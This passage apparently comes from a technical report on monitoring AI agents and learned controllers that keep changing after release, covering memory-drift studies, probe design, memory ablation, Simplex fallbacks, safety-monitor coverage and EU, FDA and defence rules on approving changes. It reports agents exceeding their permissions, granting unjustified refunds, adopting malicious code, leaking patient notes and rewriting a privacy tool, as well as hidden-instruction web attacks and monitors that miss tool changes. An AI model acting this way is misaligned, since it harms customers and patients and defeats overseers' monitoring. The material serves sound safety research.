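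In a further experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history over 100 simulated customer conversations. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating between rounds 50 and 60. When the researchers retrained model weights instead, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

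The evidence for abrupt change comes from one model and ten test requests, so each changed answer moves the result by 10 points. Abrupt change is still plausible because a newly stored case can affect the next request. Engineers should therefore run probes after each write or batch of writes to memory, not just once a month. If they save a copy of memory after every round, four tests are enough to find which of ten rounds changed a particular answer.

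Shao and colleagues also told agents to treat memories as references, not rules. This instruction lowered the unsafe rate in the 40 cases from 71.8 to 51.4 percent and raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Neither agent returned to the behaviour it showed without memory.

### The February 2026 follow-up

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory test on 11 newer models, using 40 cases in the same four fields. Each model ran without the memory, with it, and with it plus a safety warning. The table gives the average unsafe rate across the 11 models.

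| Field | No memory | With memory | Memory and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Comparison with an unmodified model is needed to tell how much of the unsafe behaviour is due to memory. In sales, the models gave unsafe answers in 81 percent of cases with memory, but they already did so in 48 percent without it. These figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in service rose from 0 to 100 percent with memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memory.

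In the tool tests, agents unsafely reused tools they had created in 24 to 56 percent of 25 cases and adopted malicious code in 82 to 95 percent of 371 cases. Liu and colleagues report rates of zero before the agents could create or adopt tools. In the reuse test, the rate had to be zero because the test counts only unsafe outcomes that involve a stored tool, so it doesn't show that an agent without stored tools would have done the second task safely. A fairer baseline would give the same second task to an agent with an empty tool library.

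Liu and colleagues also let OpenClaw agents read and post for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents recorded what they learned in their context and in new text files, logs, Python code, SOUL files and skill files. A monitor that checks only the memory file would miss most of these records. How much an agent rewrote its SOUL file depended on the underlying model and on how cautious the original file was.

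This learning did not make the agents less safe. The researchers took the SOUL file that one agent had rewritten, gave it to four models, and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 1 to 0, 11 to 10, 7 to 4 and 16 to 10. Even the largest fall could be due to chance, although the number fell for all four models. The likely reason is that the agents had been reading about safety, which 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed.

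### Running fixed tasks with memory empty and full

Counting an agent's mistakes over time can be a misleading way to monitor it, because its work may be changing too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Unsafe replies mounted up both for this agent and for one with no memory, as the emails became more sensitive.

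To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues:

1. saved copies of the agent's memory after different numbers of tasks;
2. ran the same probes on each copy, without letting the agent store anything from them;
3. ran the same probes with an empty memory;
4. counted a violation as memory-induced if the run with memory was unsafe, the run without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

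The rate of memory-induced violations tended to rise as memory grew, both in office assistants with various memory designs and in agents like OpenClaw. None of these agents faced an attacker. In a typical failure, an assistant at a medical practice retrieved one patient's notes while answering a different patient.

The tracing in the last step is important because an unsafe run with memory can be paired with a safe run without it by chance. If memory has no effect and each run has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, this will happen in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of pairs. Engineers can also correct for this by counting the pairs in which only the run without memory is unsafe.

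*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. A search procedure generated 3,435 candidate safety tests, of which the learning agents failed 32 percent and the copies 24 percent. The results differed in both directions, with only the learning agent failing in 514 tests and only the copy failing in 242. That gap is far too large to be chance. The paper's headline result is that the learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the copies none, but those tests were selected because the learning agent had failed them and the copy had passed. Neither set of figures estimates how often learning causes harm, because even the full set of candidates came from a search for failures.

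Repeated runs are just as necessary for measuring ability. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 33 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, had the model repeatedly rewrite correct solutions into general lessons, and ran the whole experiment ten times.

| Memory | Average solved per run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
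|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% (standard deviation 5.4) | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 round of rewriting | 55.1% (4.9) | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5% (5.3) | 20 of 33 |

The first drop in the average is too small to distinguish from random variation, but the drop after ten rounds is large enough. The last column shows damage sooner because it reveals puzzles that the agent no longer solves at all. Some of that early loss may arise because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved without memory.

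Memory can also improve an agent's performance at first and harm it later. When Zhang and colleagues let coding agents manage their own memory, one based on Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 percent without memory to 58 percent, then fell to 48 percent by step 400. One based on DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28 to 40 percent, then fell to 18 percent. An engineer who tested the DeepSeek agent only near its peak would have approved a memory process that later made it worse than its baseline. The order of learning also matters. Lessons that a model wrote from all the experiences at once worked better than lessons it revised batch by batch, so an engineer rebuilding a memory from the logs has to repeat the original sequence of updates.

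The run with empty memory should otherwise be identical to the run it is compared with. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compares agents told to use a persistent memory with agents that get no such instruction and lose their memory between attempts. This measures the combined effect of the instruction and the memory, a limitation noted in the paper. A cleaner baseline would give agents the same instruction but an empty memory.

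### Statistics on sequences of actions

Probes cover only prepared tasks, but engineers can also look for changes in the agent's ordinary work by recording the kinds of action it takes and their order. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, labels each step with one of four letters: X for exploring (such as reading a file), E for executing (writing a file or running a command), P for planning and V for verifying. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, writes a fix and runs the tests produces X-X-E-V.

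Eight features summarise each sequence:

- its length
- the number of exploring steps in a row at the end
- the share of exploring in the last five steps
- how often the letter changes
- whether planning appears in the second half
- whether a check follows the latest plan
- the longest run of E
- the ratio of X to X and E combined

Deng collected 347 task records from one agent system over eight days. The agent succeeded in 92.5 percent of tasks. It spent 47 percent of its steps exploring and 3 percent verifying, and it verified results immediately after only 2.1 percent of executions. The share of steps spent planning had the strongest correlation with success, at −0.256, meaning that tasks with a larger share of planning tended to succeed less often. Tasks containing the pattern P-X-P succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, about 10 percentage points below the rate for other tasks.

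These correlations don't establish that planning causes failure, because hard tasks may require more planning and fail more often. A correlation of −0.256 accounts for less than 7 percent of the variation in success. P-X-P was the only three-letter pattern with a statistically significant disadvantage, but four letters form 64 such patterns. If an analyst tested all of them at the 5 percent level, about three would appear significant by chance.

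Deng also built a program that warns the agent when it falls into patterns such as long exploration. The agent succeeded in 88.1 percent of the 101 tasks before Deng introduced the program and 94.3 percent of the 246 tasks after. This was not a randomised trial, and the tasks may have become easier. The prompt stayed fixed during the eight days, but the agent had a persistent memory, so some of the improvement could have come from its own learning.

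Two of the findings, long runs of exploration and a lack of verification in failed tasks, also appeared in 2,000 records from a separate coding agent. The records came from three sizes of the Llama model, and the largest verified most often. Deng therefore proposes using about 28 numbers, including the frequencies of letters and of transitions between them, as a fingerprint that would reveal a change in behaviour after a model update. However, the study did not compare an agent with an earlier version of itself.

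Deng suggests that 50 records are enough for a fingerprint. That may be true of common actions, but rare transitions need many more. Fifty tasks of average length contain only about 160 executing steps, and one would expect three or four of these to be followed by a check. If the agent stopped checking, the engineer would see no checks, but that would also happen about 3 percent of the time if the agent hadn't changed.

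The letters also don't record the purpose of an action. A service agent that looks up an order and grants a refund produces X-E whether or not the customer deserved the refund, so it could learn to refund everybody without changing its fingerprint. Engineers can add a separate letter for refunds, as long as they know beforehand which actions matter.

### Removing single memories

Once a comparison shows that memory changed a decision, engineers can look for the item responsible by removing items one at a time. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) start just before an action and rewrite one retrieved memory, removing the suspect instruction but keeping the useful facts. They then run the agent to the end of the task with each version of the memory and record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack or a policy violation, or turned a failed task into a successful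 one.

An agent may act differently by chance, so Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each of the four outcomes. This reduces false findings but doesn't eliminate them. If the next action differs by chance in 20 percent of pairs, it will differ in at least two of the three pairs about 10 percent of the time. They also use the same random seed for both runs in a pair, which should make chance differences less common.

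With four retrieved memories and three repeats, the method needs 12 altered runs and 3 original ones at each step. This takes a lot of computation, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the results from information available to the agent before it acts. In the hardest of three test sets, about 4 percent of memories were harmful. The predictor flagged 55 percent of these at a setting that also flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 such memories, it would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. The harmful memories in these tests came from simulated attackers, so the predictor may do worse on bad lessons that an agent writes for itself.

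As with the layers of a network, removing one memory at a time can miss the cause when the agent can learn the same thing from several memories, such as five refunds with five-star ratings. Engineers should also test each memory alone and remove whole groups. *ConMem* (2026) suggests testing a memory on three kinds of request: one where it should help, one where it is irrelevant, and one where changed circumstances make it wrong to use. The refund memories might look useful on the first kind and cause harm on the third.

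Removing a text suspected of causing a behaviour sometimes shows that the text was not responsible. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five agents in a simulated world without their SOUL files and with a simpler system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. Five agents are too few to rule out a modest effect.

A tool needs its own test, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool's code is faulty. In one *SEABench* run, an agent rewrote a tool that removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request. A monitor that read one model's reasoning prevented about 90 percent of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55 percent after changes to tools. Engineers should run the saved tool directly on difficult inputs and compare its output with that of the earlier version.

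A log of changes should include every version of the rule for choosing which updates to keep, as well as the changes themselves. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that this rule may also have changed. If an agent rewrites its instructions from "save solutions that passed review" to "save solutions that users liked", each later entry may look normal.

### Random variation and silent changes to the model

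Repeated runs can show that a behaviour is not a fluke, but they can't show that the agent learned it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that exceeded their permissions during a task, and ran each task four times. When an agent exceeded its permissions on a task at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 percent of runs. The test involved no learning between tasks. An engineer who first noticed this behaviour in service could easily mistake it for something new, unless the baseline record contained repeated runs of similar tasks.

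Memory can change an agent's behaviour in a consistent way. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) ran psychological tests on language-model agents with and without memory, using five random seeds. Memory made agents more likely than people to repeat their earlier decisions. The overall effect of memory went in the same direction with every seed, but five seeds were too few to rank the memory designs within a task.

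The underlying model can change as well. Many companies use a model through a provider's service, and the provider may alter it without changing its name. The agent's behaviour can then shift while its memory and tools stay the same. Engineers can detect this by regularly running the probe set with the memory and tools from the approved baseline. Because these are the same as at release, any change in behaviour beyond normal variation must come from the model or other software.

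For example, suppose the agent gave unjustified refunds in 2 percent of probes at release. It now does so in 5 percent with its baseline memory and 14 percent with its current memory. Changes to the model or other software account for 3 points of the increase, and changes to memory account for 9 points under the current model. The same memory changes might have had a smaller effect on the old model. In the OpenClaw experiment, one SOUL file reduced successful attacks by 20 points on one model and by 3 on another. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, nobody can measure this interaction, because only the baseline's recorded answers remain.

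### A different agent for every user

Personalised agents start from the same baseline and diverge as they learn about their users. Stored facts about a user can also affect how an agent handles other subjects. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored facts shifted how models reasoned about open-ended advice by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. The user may want such a shift, so a difference between two users' agents is not evidence of a fault.

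An average across agents can be misleading. Suppose one user's agent grants 5 percent of refund requests and another's grants 20 percent, and each handles 100 requests a month. The overall rate is 12.5 percent. If the second agent's workload triples, the overall rate rises to 16.25 percent even though neither agent has changed, so engineers have to compare each agent with its own past behaviour.

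Random-effects models do this for many individuals at once. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) describes their use with people, to separate stable differences between individuals from change within one. For agents, a simple version is

rate for agent i at time t = overall average + usual difference of agent i + change in agent i by time t

The model estimates an agent's usual difference both from that agent's records and from how much agents vary in general, which helps when each agent has few records. For example, an agent that handles 20 requests a month and goes from granting 5 percent of them to granting 15 percent will grant about three instead of one, too small a change to distinguish from chance. But using other agents' records also pulls each estimate towards the average, so the model may underestimate a sudden change in a single agent, such as the one at round 60.

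A shared probe set provides more data on each agent. Engineers can load a copy of each user's memory into the same model, run 200 probes, and compare the results with those for an empty memory and for earlier copies of that user's memory. A rise in unjustified refunds from about 10 to about 30 in 200 probes is easy to detect. The probes should include requests where personal facts should matter and others where they should not. A change confined to the first group is probably personalisation, while a change in the second deserves investigation even if the user is happy with the agent.

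## Acting on an alarm and renewing approval

After an alarm, engineers can keep watching, stop the learning but leave the controller running, restore an earlier learned state, hand control to a fallback controller, or accept the change. They may have to choose before they know the cause. The choice depends on how soon the behaviour could do harm and whether the alternative would work better in current conditions.

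| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The change is small, within the declared limits and slow to do harm | Harm accumulates along with the evidence |
| Stop learning, keep acting | The current policy is acceptable but still moving | The frozen policy falls behind if conditions keep changing |
| Restore an earlier state | Learning caused the fault, and the earlier state works in present conditions | The machine or its surroundings have changed since |
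| Hand over to a fallback controller | Harm could follow within seconds, or nobody knows the cause | The fallback can't cope with the current situation |
| Accept the change | It serves the declared purpose, and the other safeguards still work with it | Small losses add up over several acceptances |

Before choosing to keep monitoring after an alarm instead of intervening, engineers can estimate how much extra harm is likely while they wait. For the warehouse vehicle, two extra late stops a shift may be tolerable in empty aisles but not near people.

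Stopping the learning in time would have kept the boat's gain below the level at which the boat began to oscillate. The same response would have done harm on the rusting pendulum, because a frozen policy couldn't cope with the rising friction. Stopping a language-model agent's learning means blocking retraining as well as changes to its memory, instructions and tools.

Restoring an earlier state only delays the problem if nobody corrects what caused it. If the boat's crew reset the gain but kept the learning rule, the gain would climb to the dangerous value again. Restoring an old copy of an agent's memory also loses everything useful that customers have told it since, and may bring back personal data that somebody has asked the company to delete. Restoring the memory can't recover refunds the agent has already paid. If tests have identified the memories responsible, removing only those does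 less damage.

### When restoring the baseline is dangerous

Consider an aircraft whose nose, once disturbed, tends to move further from level. Let x be the error in its pitch angle, b the effectiveness of its tail surface and k the controller's gain. In simplified form, the error changes at the rate

x′ = x − bkx = (1 − bk)x

On the undamaged aircraft, b is 1. With the baseline gain of 1.5, the rate is −0.5x and the error decays. When the aircraft loses half its tail surface, b falls to 0.5. The baseline gain then gives a rate of +0.25x, and the error doubles about every 2.8 seconds. A controller that has learned a gain of 3 restores the rate to −0.5x.

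A monitor that measures distance from the baseline would raise an alarm here, because the gain has doubled. If the alarm triggered an automatic return to the baseline, a flyable aircraft would become unstable.

The six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues damaged is a milder real case. Its standard gait would have been several times slower than the gaits it found by trial. But an old policy can still work on a damaged machine. After the computer froze a tail surface on NASA's F-15, pilots could still fly with the conventional control law, so disconnecting the learning network was a sound response.

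Before release, engineers can simulate the baseline controller with each likely fault and record where it still works. After an alarm, they should restore the baseline only if the record shows that it works in the machine's present condition. If the machine is damaged, a controller state saved after the damage may be a better choice than the approved baseline. Engineers should also switch controllers gradually, as was done on the F-15.

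### The Simplex arrangement

A person may not have time to choose a response. The Simplex architecture automates the choice with a monitor that switches between a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe and a simpler one that engineers trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the architecture's designers wanted a safe way to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to upgrade controllers while they were running. Engineers have since used learned controllers in the high-performance role.

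The switching rule has to hand over while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's fallback takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of v it needs

0.2v + v² / 4

metres to stop. At 2 metres per second that is 1.4 metres, so the monitor must switch at least 1.4 metres from an obstacle. The calculation uses the vehicle's speed and brakes but nothing about the neural network, so learning can't invalidate it. What learning can do is take the vehicle outside the speeds for which engineers chose the switching distance. At 3 metres per second, the fallback needs 2.85 metres.

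The fallback also depends on an accurate model of the machine. *Runtime Learning Machine*, a paper on robots that learn during operation, points out that a fixed fallback becomes unreliable when the real machine no longer matches that model, as with the damaged tail. It describes tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with random disturbances and friction outside the training range. Versions with a conventional Simplex fallback left the safe region, while a version whose fallback updated its model from current readings stayed inside. In that version, the learner was also trained on the fallback's actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the model.

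### A robot that learns under supervision

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, developed this idea for four-legged robots that learn while they walk. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define a safe region, for example a range of speeds and body heights.
2. Inside it they mark a smaller region where the learner controls the robot and learns from its own experience.
3. When the robot reaches the edge of the smaller region, a trigger hands control to the fallback.
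4. The fallback updates a physical model of the robot from the latest readings, and uses it to calculate commands that bring the robot back.
5. After a set number of steps, the learner takes over again.
6. The learner also trains on recordings of these recoveries, and uses more of them when the robot is near the edge of the safe region.

In an earlier version of the system, described by Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, a simulated robot had a target speed of 0.4 metres a second and a target height of 0.3 metres for its centre of mass. The safe region allowed errors of up to 0.4 metres a second in speed and 0.15 metres in height. The inner region was 70 percent as wide, so the fallback took over at an error of 0.28 metres a second or 0.105 metres. Its target was then 15 percent of the error at handover, which is 0.042 metres a second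 for speed.

Both groups of experiments used a simulated landscape with uneven ground and obstacles. These are the results of the earlier one.

| Controller | Outcome | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner after 1,500 episodes | Collided after two waypoints | – | – |
| Learner after 3,000 episodes | Reached the destination | 48.6 s | 23,763 J |
| Learner after 4,500 episodes | Reached the destination | 45.4 s | 22,278 J |
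| Fallback alone | Reached the destination | 59.3 s | 29,271 J |

The collision shows that a safety guarantee covers only the conditions its designers specified. The safe region in this experiment limited speed and height, and a robot can hit a tree while staying within both limits.

In the later experiment, which added patches of ice, the full system finished in 45.3 seconds and used 19 percent less energy than the fallback alone, which took 55.5 seconds. Two existing designs with fixed fallbacks each passed only two of the four waypoints before one robot fell and the other collided. Mao and colleagues give a single result for each controller, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but letting the robot learn clearly worked better than using the fallback alone.

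They also tested the method on a real robot. A policy trained in simulation and then run unchanged could not keep the robot safe. With the fallback in place, the robot stayed within its limits despite kicks, pushes and a weight of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the learner walked safely even with the fallback switched off. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the error in the physical model stays below a known bound. Mao and colleagues added a mechanism that estimates this error during operation and compensates when it grows too large.

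In the cart-and-pole tests, the fallback rarely had to act after the 50th episode. Engineers can also track how often the fallback acts in service. If it goes from taking over once a day to once an hour, either the learner has got worse or conditions have changed. A falling rate is less informative, because the learner may be getting into trouble that the monitor doesn't recognise.

### When a better driver weakens the safety monitor

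In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how improving a controller affects the fixed monitor working alongside it. A neural network drove a car in the CARLA simulator, and a separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake.

The researchers saved five versions of the network during training. They tested each on 2,400 trips, made up of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. First they ran every trip without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the same actions with the monitor running, and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented in this way. If the driver alone crashes r times per kilometre and the monitor's coverage is c, the complete car crashes

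r × (1 − c)

times per kilometre. The next table compares the second version of the driver with the fifth, which had trained for longest.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km, complete car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
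| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the driver improved but the complete car got worse. With twice as many vehicles, the driver alone crashed 26 percent less often, but the complete car crashed 18 percent more often. The driver had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. To keep the car as safe as before at this traffic level, the monitor needed a coverage of at least 66 percent.

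An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage once and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the new version. The true average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 percent too low.

These were poor drivers at an early stage of training, and the researchers do not expect the numbers to apply to real cars. The versions also came from training rather than from learning in service. The monitor's false alarms never made the car brake, so the monitor could not cause crashes. The study shows that the effect can happen but does not measure how often it does. That is enough to rule out a common safety argument, that engineers can test the monitor once and then check only that each new controller is no worse than the last. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change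 to the learned part.

The same applies to anything else that depends on how the controller usually behaves. A person supervising a vehicle has learned to anticipate its old mistakes, and a fallback may have to take over at speeds at which it has never operated.

### Setting a new baseline

Accepting a change means approving one particular learned state. If the controller goes on learning during the tests, the version that passes is no longer the version in use. Engineers therefore need to:

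1. freeze a copy of the learned state and test that copy;
2. compare it with the current baseline and the original one, in old conditions as well as new;
3. retest the monitor, the fallback and the handover between them;
4. measure the new normal rates over repeated runs, and reset the detectors to match;
5. record who accepted the change and why, and keep the old baseline in runnable form.

If they accept a late-braking rate of 4 percent but leave the old CUSUM test in place, it will raise an alarm roughly every 3,500 approaches even though nothing further has changed. If they reset the test without keeping the original baseline, small declines accepted one at a time can add up to a large loss, as in the simulated medical software that got a little worse with each approved update.

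A new baseline also needs somebody with the authority to approve it. In regulated fields, that may be an outside body.

### What the EU AI Act treats as a new system

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that it meets the Act's requirements before release, a process called conformity assessment. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes Article 3(23), which defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

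Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes then. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes this exception to cover both online learning and periodic retraining, provided that the permitted range of updates and the expected shifts in performance are settled beforehand.

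These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The Omnibus gives unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for plans to monitor systems after release by 2 September 2027.

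The boundary between routine learning and a substantial modification is still unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a system that ranks job applicants. Its owner regularly retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this needs a new assessment depends on which changes were anticipated in the first one. Providers can choose a broader first assessment, which takes more work but leaves more room for later learning. CERRE's series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in a predictable rule but bear no responsibility for the series' content.

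CERRE's hospital example resembles the problem with the driving monitor. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its provider declared the change in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification, but the other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on. The hospital's care can therefore become less safe even though no system has changed in the legal sense.

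Agents are even harder to fit into the Act, because their memory and tools can change in ways nobody listed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. One possible solution is to limit what can change, which *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes for agents that assess credit. The model stays fixed, and the agent can alter only the software and instructions around it. It can make only a fixed set of edits, and each must pass a fixed admission rule. The provider can then describe every version the agent could become before releasing it. This is a proposed way to satisfy Article 43(4), and no regulator has approved it.

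### A pre-approved limit and a change that crosses it

Suppose the warehouse vehicle is a high-risk system, and its monitor switches control to the fallback 2 metres from an obstacle. The fallback needs 1.92 metres to stop from 2.4 metres per second and 2.06 metres from 2.5, according to the stopping formula. The provider therefore tests speeds up to 2.4 metres per second and documents that limit, along with a late-braking limit of 4 percent. The vehicle then learns to make deliveries faster.

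| | Baseline | Approved limit | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per hour | 20 | – | 22 | 24 |
| Late braking | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Top speed (m/s) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Distance the fallback needs (m) | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 2.21 |

The March version differs from the baseline but stays within the limits, so the provider can keep using it without a new assessment. The June version delivers more and brakes late less often than the March version, but it exceeds the speed limit. At the June version's top speed, the fallback would need 21 centimetres more stopping distance than it has. The provider did not foresee this change, and it affects the system's safety, so it is very likely a substantial modification.

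The provider can restore the March version if it still works in current conditions. If the provider wants the extra speed, it can make the monitor switch at 2.5 metres instead, retest the monitor and fallback with the June version, and seek a new assessment. CERRE notes that general EU product guidance doesn't require a provider to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A simpler protection is to cap the speed at 2.4 in software that learning can't alter, although engineers still have to test how the vehicle behaves when the cap overrides the network.

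A limit on a rate is harder to apply than a limit on speed. Suppose a later version brakes late 35 times in 1,000 approaches, and the limit is 4 percent. The measured rate is 3.5 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2.4 to 4.6, so the true rate may be above the limit. At the same measured rate, it would take about 5,200 approaches to bring the top of the interval below the limit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify the confidence with which a claim of conformity must hold, or for how long. The provider should write the sample size and the statistical test into the limit itself. Otherwise people can argue afterwards about whether the controller crossed it.

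### Medical devices, weapons and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Under its final guidance of December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically. A change of a permitted kind still falls outside the plan if the manufacturer skips the agreed tests.

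The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as issued in January 2023, is stricter. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change requires new verification and testing to confirm that the weapon's critical safety features have not degraded. Software tests must check for new operating states, and the department must test those further as necessary. A Congressional Research Service summary gives machine learning as an example of what might change a system's operating state.

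Aviation has no settled way to approve a controller that learns in flight. The FAA's roadmap leaves such controllers to research, and EASA's proposed rules exclude them. The table therefore shows only how the roadmap treats retrained versions of a static system.

| Authority | Change allowed under the existing approval | Change that needs new approval or testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Learning that the provider defined, assessed and documented beforehand | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose |
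| FDA | A change listed in the authorised plan and tested by its protocol | A significant change outside the plan |
| Directive 3000.09 | No general exemption for planned learning | Any change after initial operational testing |
| FAA roadmap | None for a retrained version | Every new version |

The AI Act would let the March version of the warehouse vehicle continue operating because it stayed within limits that the provider had assessed. An approach like the FDA's would also require the company to have run the agreed tests on that version. Under a rule like the Defense Department's, the company would have to retest it even though it had crossed no limit.
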